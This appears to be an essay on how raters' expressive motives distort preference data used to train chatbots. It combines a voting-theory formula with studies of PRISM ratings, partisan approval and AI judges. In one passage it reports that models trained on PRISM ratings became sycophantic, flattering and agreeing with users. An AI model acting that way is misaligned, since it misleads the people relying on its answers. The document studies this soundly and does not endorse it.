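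Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from raters' picks. If raters pick answer 1 over answer 2 in 69% of comparisons, answer 1's inferred reward lead is 0.8. Often only one person rates a given pair, so developers train a neural network to score answers from their text, adjusting it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Only the leads affect the fit, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it.

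The formula allows for a rater sometimes picking the answer she likes less by mistake, which happens more often when she likes the two about equally. But it counts everything systematic in her picks as reward, so an answer she reliably favours gets a higher reward regardless of why she favours it.

### Adding an expressive term

A rater could weigh the result against the pleasure of expressing herself, as a voter does in the low-cost theory. Let *v* be the outcome difference, which is how much more she would value a chatbot that gives answers like answer 1 than one that gives answers like answer 2. Let *e* be the expressive difference, which is how much more she values the act of endorsing answer 1. Finally, let *s* be how far she feels that her answer matters, from 0 if it changes nothing to 1 if she alone decides what the chatbot does. The lead she acts on is then

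*lead* = *s* × *v* + *e*

This places the voting formula inside Bradley–Terry. The combination is an inference, not an established result. Here *s* is looser than a pivot probability because it stands for a feeling rather than a calculated chance.

Suppose Joan is comparing the vague, gloomy answer about unemployment (answer 1) with the one that gives the official figures (answer 2). She would be much worse off with a gloomy chatbot, so *v* is −10. She enjoys marking down good news about a government she opposes, so *e* is +1. She is one of thousands of raters and feels that her answer hardly matters, so *s* is 0.02. Her lead is

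0.02 × (−10) + 1 = 0.8

and she picks the gloomy answer about 69% of the time. If she felt that her answer mattered a good deal, with *s* at 0.5, her lead would be −4 and she would pick it about 2% of the time. She switches sides when *s* passes 0.1, although she wants the same thing throughout.

A learner that fits Bradley–Terry to the low-stakes picks assigns the gloomy answer a reward 0.8 higher than the other answer's. It gets the direction of Joan's preference for accurate answers wrong, not just the strength. If nothing restrains the reinforcement learning that follows, the chatbot gives the gloomy answer every time, and Joan gets the full −10 that she had discounted to −0.2 when she was rating.

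In practice, developers penalise the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which the chance of an answer is proportional to its original chance times exp(reward ÷ penalty weight). If the chatbot was originally equally likely to give either answer, a penalty weight of 1 makes it give the gloomy one 69% of the time, the same rate at which Joan picked it. A weight of 0.2 raises this to 98%, so the chatbot can favour an answer much more strongly than Joan did.

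### Why more ratings don't help

With 100 ratings from people like Joan, a developer would know the 69% to within about nine percentage points, and with 10,000, to within one. As ratings accumulate, the estimated lead gets closer to 0.8, which correctly describes how these people rate but isn't what the developer wants to learn.

The usual checks won't reveal the problem either, because developers test a reward model on ratings that were kept out of training but contain the same expressive term. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of raters who don't notice when someone swaps their answers, found that training reward models on the resulting unreliable ratings caused no visible change in standard evaluation scores. Joan's ratings are reliable, so checking them for consistency wouldn't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their consistency tests, which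 can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

Whether more raters would help depends on what they like to express. Suppose half of them support the government, with the same *v* and *s* as Joan but an *e* of −1. These supporters pick the gloomy answer 23% of the time. Together the two camps pick it 46% of the time, which gives a lead of −0.16. The lead now has the right sign because the two kinds of cheering nearly cancel out, but a developer would infer that the raters are almost indifferent.

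But many people enjoy endorsing kindness or fairness, and few enjoy endorsing their opposites, so on such questions adding more raters doesn't cancel *e*. Technical methods for removing bias have the same limit. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a learner can isolate the unbiased part of people's judgments under certain conditions, one of which is that no irrelevant influence affects every rater. The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns how far to trust each rater and reverses the ratings of those who seem to be systematically wrong. Since a reward and its reverse can fit the ratings equally well, the method needs a reliable majority to start from. If most raters were like Joan, it could reverse the ratings of the few who rated for the outcome.

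The published model closest to the formula for Joan's lead describes inattentive raters. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) writes the lead behind a rater's pick as a default tendency plus her attention times the true difference in reward. The default could be a preference for concise answers, say, or for whichever answer comes first. Attention corresponds to *s* and the default to *e*, so Xing's results apply here too, although the paper isn't about expression.

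A consistent default can be undetectable in the data. If each answer has its own fixed appeal, Bradley–Terry fits the data perfectly, and the learned reward is the attended value plus the appeal. The ranking is wrong wherever the appeal is the larger of the two. No number of ratings can separate reward, attention and default. The people in this table want very different things, but they all have a lead of 0.8 and pick the gloomy answer 69% of the time.

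| Rater | *v* | *s* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants accurate answers, feels powerless, enjoys a small cheer | −10 | 0.02 | +1 |
| Wants gloomy answers and isn't expressing anything | +40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Doesn't care what the chatbot says | 0 | 0.02 | +0.8 |
| Wants accurate answers, feels powerful, is fiercely loyal | −10 | 0.5 | +5.8 |

Uneven attention can distort a ranking even when nobody has a default. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, while A's advantages are hard to notice. At one setting, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is correct in every pair, yet Bradley–Terry ranks B above A because B beats C much more often than A does. A similar distortion could occur if raters feel that more is at stake in some comparisons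 and take those more seriously.

### Two levels of stakes

The table also suggests a way out. If the raters in it all came to feel that their answers mattered more, they would stop agreeing. In the formula, the lead is a straight line in *s*, with *v* as its slope and *e* as its height where *s* is zero. One point doesn't determine a line, but two points do. A researcher who knows that Joan's lead is 0.8 when *s* is 0.02, and −4 when *s* is 0.5, can calculate

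*v* = (0.8 − (−4)) / (0.02 − 0.5) = −10

and then *e* = 0.8 − 0.02 × (−10) = 1. She has recovered both of Joan's motives from nothing but picks.

To do this, she has to know *s*, but she controls only what she tells raters, not what they feel. Suppose she announces that half of all ratings will shape the chatbot, and takes *s* to be 0.5. The raters are sceptical, so the *s* they feel is only 0.1. Their lead falls to 0, meaning they split evenly, and she calculates that *v* is about −1.7. If they ignore her, their lead stays at 0.8 and she concludes that they don't care about the outcome. These mistakes distort her estimate of the size of *v* but don't reverse its direction, because any real rise in *s* moves people towards what they want.

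The researcher also has to assume that *e* stays the same when the stakes rise, which is harder to believe. People may value showing loyalty more when their rating counts. If Joan's *e* rose from 1 to 7, her lead at the higher stakes would be +2, and the researcher would calculate a *v* of +2.5 and conclude that Joan wants a gloomy chatbot. The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who doesn't mind what the chatbot says may find showing loyalty childish once the question is serious. Their lead would then fall, and they would seem to want accurate answers.

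Higher stakes may also make Joan think harder, a problem shared by experiments that pay people for correct answers. If she based her low-stakes pick on a congenial inference and dropped that inference when the stakes rose, then her view of *v* changed. In that case *e* might have been zero all along, and the calculation would count her biased reasoning as expression.

Finally, the calculation assumes that people's picks are equally random at both levels. If raters are more careful at high stakes, they make fewer slips, so a lead of −4 might look like −8, and the researcher would put *v* at about −18. A rater with no interest in the outcome and an *e* of 1 would seem to have a growing lead, and the researcher would conclude that she wants something she only cheers for. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result, that comparisons alone can't determine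 both the average reward of an answer and how much it varies. It proposes also collecting judgments of whether a single answer clears each of two fixed thresholds. A change in noise can shrink or exaggerate a lead but can't reverse it, so if most raters pick the gloomy answer at low stakes and the accurate one at high stakes, noise can't explain the switch.

Testing Joan at a third level of stakes partly checks these assumptions. With *s* at 0.25, her lead should be −1.5 and she should pick the gloomy answer 18% of the time. If she doesn't, at least one assumption is wrong. But if *e* grows in proportion to *s*, the check can't detect this, because the three points still lie on a straight line and the growth becomes part of the estimate of *v*.

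### Assumptions that data can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no algorithm can work out which assumptions are right, however much data it has. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns her wants into behaviour, including her biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that would turn one into the other.

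Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours such a planner, absurd as it sounds, rather than ruling it out. Among the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are that she wants nothing and just behaves that way, that she wants exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational, and that she wants the opposite and is perfectly irrational. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which all her wants are reversed and she plans against them.

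Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so observing Joan's behaviour at different stakes wouldn't defeat their argument. The two-level calculation works only because it starts from the formula *s* × *v* + *e* and counts *v* as what Joan wants from the chatbot and *e* as a feature of how she answers. They call such assumptions normative because observation can't supply them. Someone who thought that Joan's loyalty was one of her values, and that a chatbot should serve it, could accept every number and still draw a different conclusion.

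The result is less damaging than it sounds. Their argument that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones is mostly qualitative, and they point out that people often agree about what others want, presumably because of shared assumptions. In Joan's case, though, she may want gloomy answers or she may enjoy endorsing them. Both explanations are sensible, so shared common sense isn't enough to decide between them.

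Recent papers have made the limits of passive observation more precise. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds that leave identical records of a person's past but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the record is. The paper names three ways to tell the worlds apart: reliable declarations of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. Declarations are the least promising for Joan, since a declaration is another endorsement. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses interventions for a different problem, users who cling to mistaken beliefs. It adapts techniques for tampering with a learner's rewards into a diagnostic tool.

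Economists who study sequences of choices have long had the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares their work with that of AI researchers and finds that the two fields get around it by making different assumptions. Sometimes researchers can treat the goal as known, such as a serving player's goal of winning the game, and use the player's choices to infer beliefs instead. Similarly, a researcher who knew what Joan stood to gain from a pick would have one less unknown to estimate.

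### What a pick stands for

The formula for Joan's lead partly fits an existing account of human feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and adds a grounding function, which translates each option into something the machine might do. For example, someone who can switch a robot off has two options, pressing the button or leaving it alone. The grounding function translates pressing the button into the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it alone into the robot carrying on. If she presses the button, the robot can infer that she preferred it to stop.

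For comparisons, the usual translation is trivial, since picking an answer stands for getting that answer. But as Joan sees it, her pick stands for a small chance, *s*, that the chatbot will give the answer she picked, and a large chance that it will do whatever it would have done anyway. Jeon and colleagues allow an option to stand for a range of possible results, and under Joan's translation the difference between her two options is exactly *s* × *v*. Their framework can therefore represent her feeling of powerlessness, but it can't represent *e*, because it assigns reward only to what the machine does, and Joan's pleasure comes from what she does.

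Jeon and colleagues point out that people who reward or punish a robot tend to judge it against what they expected of it, so a learner that takes each reward at face value will misread them. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions she was following. Her party loyalty and how much she feels is at stake would also count as hidden context.

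"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when the learner can't see context that affects people's preferences, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously harms the few who need it. This can happen because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much depends on it. Expressive raters could do the same harm if many people who get a small pleasure from a gloomy answer about work outvote a few who are deciding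 whether to leave a job.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Expression is unlikely to affect every answer equally, since people express who they are through answers about a government but mostly not through answers about boiling an egg. Without this or a similar condition, even unlimited comparisons can't guarantee the right ranking. If the utilities include the pleasure of endorsing, even a perfect estimate of their average would include *e*.

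Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of possible utilities for each answer, which exposes disagreement. They tried it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of the answers could explain 89% of the variation in the helpfulness ratings and 77% in the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when they combined the two. The method could help reveal a split between Joan's party and its opponents, but it would miss an expressive motive that everyone shares.

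Knowing more about the raters has similar limits. Shirali and colleagues show that nobody can learn the average reward across different types of people from anonymous comparisons, but that linking just two ratings by the same person allows an improvement. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) go further. They learn a separate reward model for each group, then train the system to do as well as it can for the worst-off group. Both methods address whose preferences count, but if the groups differ mainly in what they like to cheer for, a separate reward model for each will only describe its cheering more accurately.

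### What carries over to new questions

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it matters which features of Joan's picks it learns to reward. The gloomy answer was bad news for the government, but it was also vague and pessimistic in tone. If these features always occur together, her picks can't show which one she was rewarding.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how well a reward model predicts preferences when a correlation in its training data no longer holds. They used answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and simulated raters who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. When the two scores had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the model correctly predicted 67.8% of new preferences of the same kind.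 Its accuracy fell to 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. In principle, enough data would solve this because the two scores were not perfectly correlated, but no amount of data would if they were.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested that extreme case with language models. They showed a model a series of choices in which one user always preferred, for example, an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that is fair and speaks informally. To separate the value from the style, they then had the model predict whether the same user would prefer a fair agent that speaks formally or a harm-avoiding one that speaks informally. Over about 105,000 answers from nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model did worse than the 50% expected by chance.

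Showing the models 40 choices instead of a handful made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Predictions followed some values more often than others; they followed tradition 51% of the time.

Neither prediction was strictly wrong, since the user's choices fitted both equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people check that the options showed the intended values, but those people knew which value the user held, so the check doesn't measure how well humans would do at the same task. The models learned from examples in a prompt, not from training, and they date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The benchmark also doesn't involve expressive answers. It is still good evidence that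 a language model can't be relied on to pick out the value when a value and a style both fit the same choices.

A reward model that made the same mistake with Joan's picks might reward pessimism in general, and train a chatbot to be gloomy about her job prospects, her health and her holiday plans. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying the features of answers instead of using whatever pairs are available. A developer could show Joan a cheerful answer that is bad for the government beside a gloomy one that is good for it. Her pick would show whether she was responding to the tone or to the politics, but not whether she wants a chatbot that answers that way.

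## Do the ratings used to train AI systems contain expressive answers?

Joan is invented, and the theory that makes her plausible comes from elections and surveys. But people who rate chatbot answers for pay work in conditions that suit expressive motives. Their pay doesn't usually depend on which answer they prefer, they are mostly anonymous, and each is one of hundreds or thousands. Few will notice how their ratings changed the finished chatbot. A rater therefore loses almost nothing by marking down an answer she would have wanted to rely on.

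Unlike a rater, a user who is about to act on an answer has to live with the consequences. If she picks a forecast of the job market because it flatters her party, she may make worse decisions based on it. The low-cost theory therefore predicts that the same person will judge answers more expressively as a rater than as a user. The difference should be largest for questions about politics and morality, since choosing between two recipes expresses little about a person. This is only a prediction, and it doesn't cover every rater or every user. If an employer checks ratings against reference answers, a rater could lose her job for rating expressively. And a user who presses a thumbs-down button has already read the answer and loses nothing by condemning it, so feedback buttons probably collect judgments more like a rater's.

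Much of the evidence on what ratings measure comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with chatbots about anything they liked, about their values, or about something controversial. Each person wrote an opening message, read answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the model that had scored highest. PRISM participants therefore had slightly more at stake than an ordinary rater, since a bad choice meant a worse conversation. But only the choice of top answer mattered for this, so they could give an answer they disliked a 1 instead of a 40 without affecting their own conversation.

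### Ratings that contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, none of which covers expressive ratings. They used PRISM to test whether participants had preferences to report at all. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. Of these pairs, 136 (about 20%) were inconsistent. They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various requests. In that dataset, 240 of 673 pairs (about 36%) were inconsistent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

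Neither percentage measures only wavering. In almost all of the 136 PRISM pairs, the person had written the same message twice, but the chatbot had also given the same answer in only 65, so some people may have liked one answer better than the other. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for a pool of about 44,000 pairs. Comparing the different models' answers to each opening message would produce roughly that many pairs, and people have good reason to score those answers differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points.

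Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the causes of the inconsistencies in the 44 PRISM cases where the same message, answer and model had received different scores. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement artifacts, such as a rater who apparently hadn't read the answer, and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. The sample is small and includes only cases where the scores disagreed, so it helps explain why people contradict themselves but can't be used to conclude that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes.

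Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. That figure comes from repeatedly drawing simulated panels of five raters, a size the researchers regard as typical in practice. With larger panels, fewer verdicts would presumably reverse. The researchers leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

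Removing inconsistent raters might make the problem of expressive answers worse. This is an inference, since Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss partisan raters. Someone like Joan would pass their tests, and a loyal partisan should do especially well on the test of whether a person takes coherent positions on related items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving consistent raters more weight in training. If some of those raters are consistent because they always cheer for the same side, this would give their expressive answers more weight too.

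The PluriHarms data don't show whether raters answered expressively. Left- and right-leaning raters were about equally consistent, which doesn't settle the question. The 13-point gap is ambiguous too. Consistent raters may have been more careful and noticed dangers that others missed, or some may have enjoyed condemning harmful requests, which a person can do very consistently.

Inconsistency isn't always a fault, either. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, and six of the choices recurred. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to those six between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the patients' claims were closely balanced. Some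 people seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but the choices alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

The answers that stayed the same are no easier to interpret. The patient descriptions included how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes. A participant who turned down the violent offender every time may have wanted real kidneys to go to other people, but she may also have wanted to condemn violence in a survey where nobody would die because of her answer.

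### What people say they want from a chatbot

Before rating any answers, PRISM participants said how important they considered seven qualities of an AI system's answers, including whether the answers were factual, safe and creative. If people say they value facts because saying so makes them feel sensible, they might not give factual answers higher ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 of the participants with their ratings of 29,347 answers.

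The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. One method was to count features of the text, such as the number of figures and names per 100 words as a rough sign of how factual an answer was, or the number of cautious phrases as a sign of how safe it was. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't reward these features any more than other people did. The other method was to ask how other participants had perceived each model. People who prioritized facts gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others had found factual. The effect was small, about one point on the 100-point scale for a typical difference in priorities and models. It disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with other people's opinions of a different quality, so it wasn't just due to everyone liking the better models.

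Meanwhile, people rewarded features that nobody had asked them about. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings raised the score by about 2 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered it by about 2. Cautious phrases made no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

People may have wanted safe answers even in that last result, because cautious phrases didn't make them think an answer was safer. The result therefore isn't clear evidence of expressive answers, in which people like to endorse safety but don't want it.

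Chen and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap between what people say and what they reward, and none involves expression. One is that people may not know what influences them. A participant might think she is rewarding information when she is partly rewarding length, since people perceived longer answers as more factual. The reasons participants gave for their choices matched their perceptions of the answers much better than they matched anything in the text.

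Another possible explanation is that the measurements were poor. Counting names is a crude way to judge whether an answer is informative, and only two of the seven text measures clearly matched the perceptions they were meant to measure. This explanation fits the main result well, because the gap narrowed when Chen and colleagues used a measure closer to what participants had in mind.

Averaging could account for some of that narrowing, because the average of many people's opinions is more reliable than a word count from one answer. People also tended to find the same models factual, helpful and creative. But when Chen and colleagues removed this general impression of quality, a smaller link between priorities and ratings remained.

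Finally, a single list of priorities can't describe what people want in every conversation. Participants rewarded length more and penalized refusals less when the topic was controversial.

These explanations account for most of what Chen and colleagues found, so the gap is poor evidence that people answered expressively. Some of their results are evidence against expressive answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings. They rewarded the specific thing they had asked for, as one would expect of people who wanted it. General priorities were less useful. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of using them to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and none did better than a model that used no information about the person and was right 66% of the time.

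Participants rated reflecting their own values or culture as the least important of the seven qualities in an AI system, at 54 out of 100 on average. When they explained particular choices, they gave this reason an average of 67, and it was the only one of the seven that rose. Perhaps identity affects ratings more than people expect. But participants could mark a reason as not applicable, and they did so for this one in about a fifth of the conversations on topics of their own choice. Leaving those out raises the average. Also, a person who wants answers that reflect her values may want to read them, not just be seen approving of them.

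Kirk and colleagues brought 530 of the PRISM participants back about two years later, and 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI system in 2023 still reflected their preferences. Each participant then talked with four models without knowing which was which. In 72% of cases, the model a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. But their stated favourite matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first or most often, only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

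This probably differs from the gap between Joan's marks and her decisions, though the two look alike. People may write more to a chatbot because it has misunderstood them, so the amount they write is a poor sign of what they want. The offers to pay were also hypothetical, so their close agreement with the ratings shows that people gave similar answers to two questions when neither answer cost them anything.

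Kirk and colleagues also trained models on the original PRISM ratings. These models were more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with people and flattered them too much, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations in which models did this. The pleasure of being agreed with is a consumption benefit by Hamlin and Jennings' definition, because it comes from reading the answer and not from what it means to approve of it. A rater who gives a chatbot a low rating for contradicting her party may instead be rating expressively. A measure of sycophancy can't distinguish the two, but the training result does confirm that a model can learn whatever its raters reward, whether their reasons are good or bad.

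### When the rater takes a side

Labels depend on who supplies them. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist attitudes were less likely to label anti-Black posts as toxic. But these people presumably meant what they said, so sincere disagreement can explain the difference without any expressive motive.

The closest evidence about chatbot answers comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on political issues such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, then had them rate AI answers to questions about those issues. The raters were paid and didn't know which model had written each answer. Some answers argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

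| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Agreeing with an answer raised a rater's score for it by about 0.27, or roughly one step on the five-point scale. So a rater's side clearly affects her ratings of political answers, but it's much less clear why. Someone who opposes school vouchers may mark down an argument for them because she wants chatbots to persuade people against them, because she sincerely finds the argument weak, or because she wants to show where she stands. One rater rejected a balanced answer about vouchers, saying there were "not two sides of this coin", which could reflect any of these three motives.

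Another result suggests that raters weren't always answering the question they were asked. Stray and colleagues also asked whether each answer was fair, and agreement that it was differed by no more than 2% on average between answers that argued only for the rater's own side and answers that presented both. Some people may really think a one-sided answer is fair when it takes their side. But ratings on all the questions rose and fell together, including those about trust, bias and whether the rater would use the AI in future, and Stray and colleagues conclude that they all measured a single kind of approval, motivated by ideology. Similarly, a diner who disliked the food but was asked only about the service might call the service terrible. The question about future use doesn't settle whether people meant their approval, because they could answer it without consequences too.

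If developers trained a chatbot on ratings like these, the damage would depend on the mix of raters. If raters were evenly split, the balanced answer would get the most approval by a wide margin. Based on the averages in the table, an answer arguing for one side would get more approval than the balanced one only if at least about 78% of raters were on that side. A pool of raters could be that lopsided on some issues, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis that found the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their raters were after 2022.

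In two preference datasets that Xu and colleagues discuss, raters disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and simple error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. They argue that the rest reflects the variety of human values, and that developers should preserve it for its own sake instead of reducing it to a majority verdict. They sort disagreement into errors, such as misreading the instructions, and legitimate variation. Joan's mark isn't an error in this sense, so it would count as variation. Their advice that developers publish each person's ratings, along with some information about the person, would still help anyone looking for expressive answers.

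Public rankings of models have begun to supply information about who the raters are. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes one called HUMAINE, which recruited 23,404 paid participants in Britain and the United States, with quotas for age, ethnicity and party. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports 3,740 votes by Democrats and 2,998 by Republicans in the part of this dataset it uses. With that many votes, researchers can compare the two parties' favourite models. A difference wouldn't prove that anyone voted to express party loyalty, though, since Democrats and Republicans may use chatbots for different things.

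Raters can also set their loyalties aside. In a study of political slant, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 language models, without saying which model had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats answering only to support their side would have had little reason to admit that the answers favoured it. The wording may have helped, because asking which party an answer favours gives people less opportunity to cheer for their side than asking whether they approve of the answer.

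Researchers would have to compare ratings with what the same people rely on to show that some of the ratings are expressive. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*, come close to making this comparison. In two experiments, 705 Americans said how much they trusted political headlines, then checked them with chatbots set up to lean left or right. People trusted false headlines less and true ones more after using a chatbot, even one whose politics they didn't share. They were a little more resistant when a chatbot from the other side told them that a headline that didn't suit their politics was true. They also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong.

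So people can learn from a chatbot whose politics they dislike, as Joan does when she thinks about leaving her job. But He and colleagues measured trust with another rating that had no consequences, and they didn't compare it with how people acting as raters would have marked the same answers.

None of these studies compared people's judgments of the same answers when something depended on the judgment and when nothing did. They show that a rater's side affects her ratings, but not that she gave any particular rating to express herself. They also don't show how common expressive ratings are, or whether a chatbot trained on them serves people worse. We can't use Graham's estimate for surveys instead, because the clearest evidence of partisan ratings comes from questions about values rather than facts.

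### AI systems that rate in place of people

Developers increasingly use AI systems to judge answers, because they are cheaper than people and don't get tired. An AI rater presumably doesn't use its ratings to show support for a political party, but it may still reproduce the ratings of people who do.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tests this by comparing people's accuracy ratings of news headlines with ratings from language models standing in for them. People rated politically neutral headlines as the most accurate, then headlines that suited their own side, then those that suited the other. GPT 5.2 came closest to this pattern in both direction and size. Gemma's ratings followed the same order but with smaller differences, and Llama's showed no sign of a partisan gap. A developer who replaces human raters with AI ones could therefore keep the partisan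 gap or lose it, depending on the model.

Kirk and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4o, an older model. They gave it each participant's background and written values, and had it rank the same four conversations that the participant had ranked. Across all participants, its rankings of the four models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human rankings. It did much worse for individuals, picking the person's favourite 40% of the time, while the person's own ratings predicted it 69% of the time. Simulated raters also rewarded long and sycophantic answers about as much as people did. They seem to reproduce the general tendencies of human raters, good and bad, better than the views of a particular person.

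Using AI raters could make expressive answers harder to find. Researchers can tell Joan that her next rating will decide which chatbot she gets, and see whether she changes her rating. If they tell an AI rater the same thing, it can only predict how someone like Joan would respond. It may predict another low mark if it learned mainly from ratings that people gave when nothing depended on them. No experiment described here has tested this.

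The models in these two studies were playing particular people, whereas the AI judges that developers use in training usually aren't given a political party or a biography. Such a judge could still pick up expressive tendencies from the human ratings used to train it. In constitutional AI, the judge also works from written principles, and people choose those too.

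## What do people express when they help write rules for an AI?

Constitutional AI needs written principles, and developers have sometimes asked the public to help choose them. A person voting on a principle for a chatbot is in much the same position as a citizen voting on a national constitution, and some economists think such citizens vote largely to express themselves.

### Voting on a constitution

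The usual economic case for constitutions is that they make people think beyond their own interests. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that people choosing a country's basic rules can't know how those rules will affect them in the decades to come, so they have good reason to choose rules that suit everyone. In *Expressive constitutionalism*, Brennan and Hamlin (2002) object that this overlooks that the decision is collective. A citizen voting on a constitution has no more chance of deciding the result than she has in an election, so she can approve a text because she likes what her approval expresses about her. The resulting text may record how a people sees itself more than which rules would serve it, and Brennan and Hamlin named a later essay, *Constitutions as expressive documents* (2006), after this kind of text.

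Crampton and Farrant (2003), in *Expressive and Instrumental Voting*, think the problem is worse for constitutions than for ordinary laws. A voter who can't tell how a rule will affect her has little personal stake in the result, even before she considers how unlikely her vote is to decide it, though an altruist can still ask which rules would be better for everyone. Constitutions also deal with rights and justice, which people enjoy taking a stand on. Constitutional questions therefore come "expressively pre-packaged", while politicians have to work to turn a referendum on car insurance into a battle between "the little guy" and "big corporate interests".

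Brennan and Hamlin's remedy is for a small convention to write the constitution. The organisers could pick its members by lot, like a jury, and keep it small enough that each member has a real chance of deciding the outcome. Crampton and Farrant reply with a version of the story of Ulysses, in which his sailors love to boast that they would dare to hear the Sirens sing. If the whole crew votes on the route, they choose the Sirens, who will probably eat them. If a small committee chooses, its members avoid the Sirens because their votes count, but they sell everyone else to slavers on the way home. If the crew can overrule the committee, they choose the Sirens again.

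The story assumes that people vote differently when their votes count for more, and voting experiments only partly support this. It still describes a real difficulty for anyone who wants rules for an AI system, because a large public has little reason to think about consequences and a small company has its own interests.

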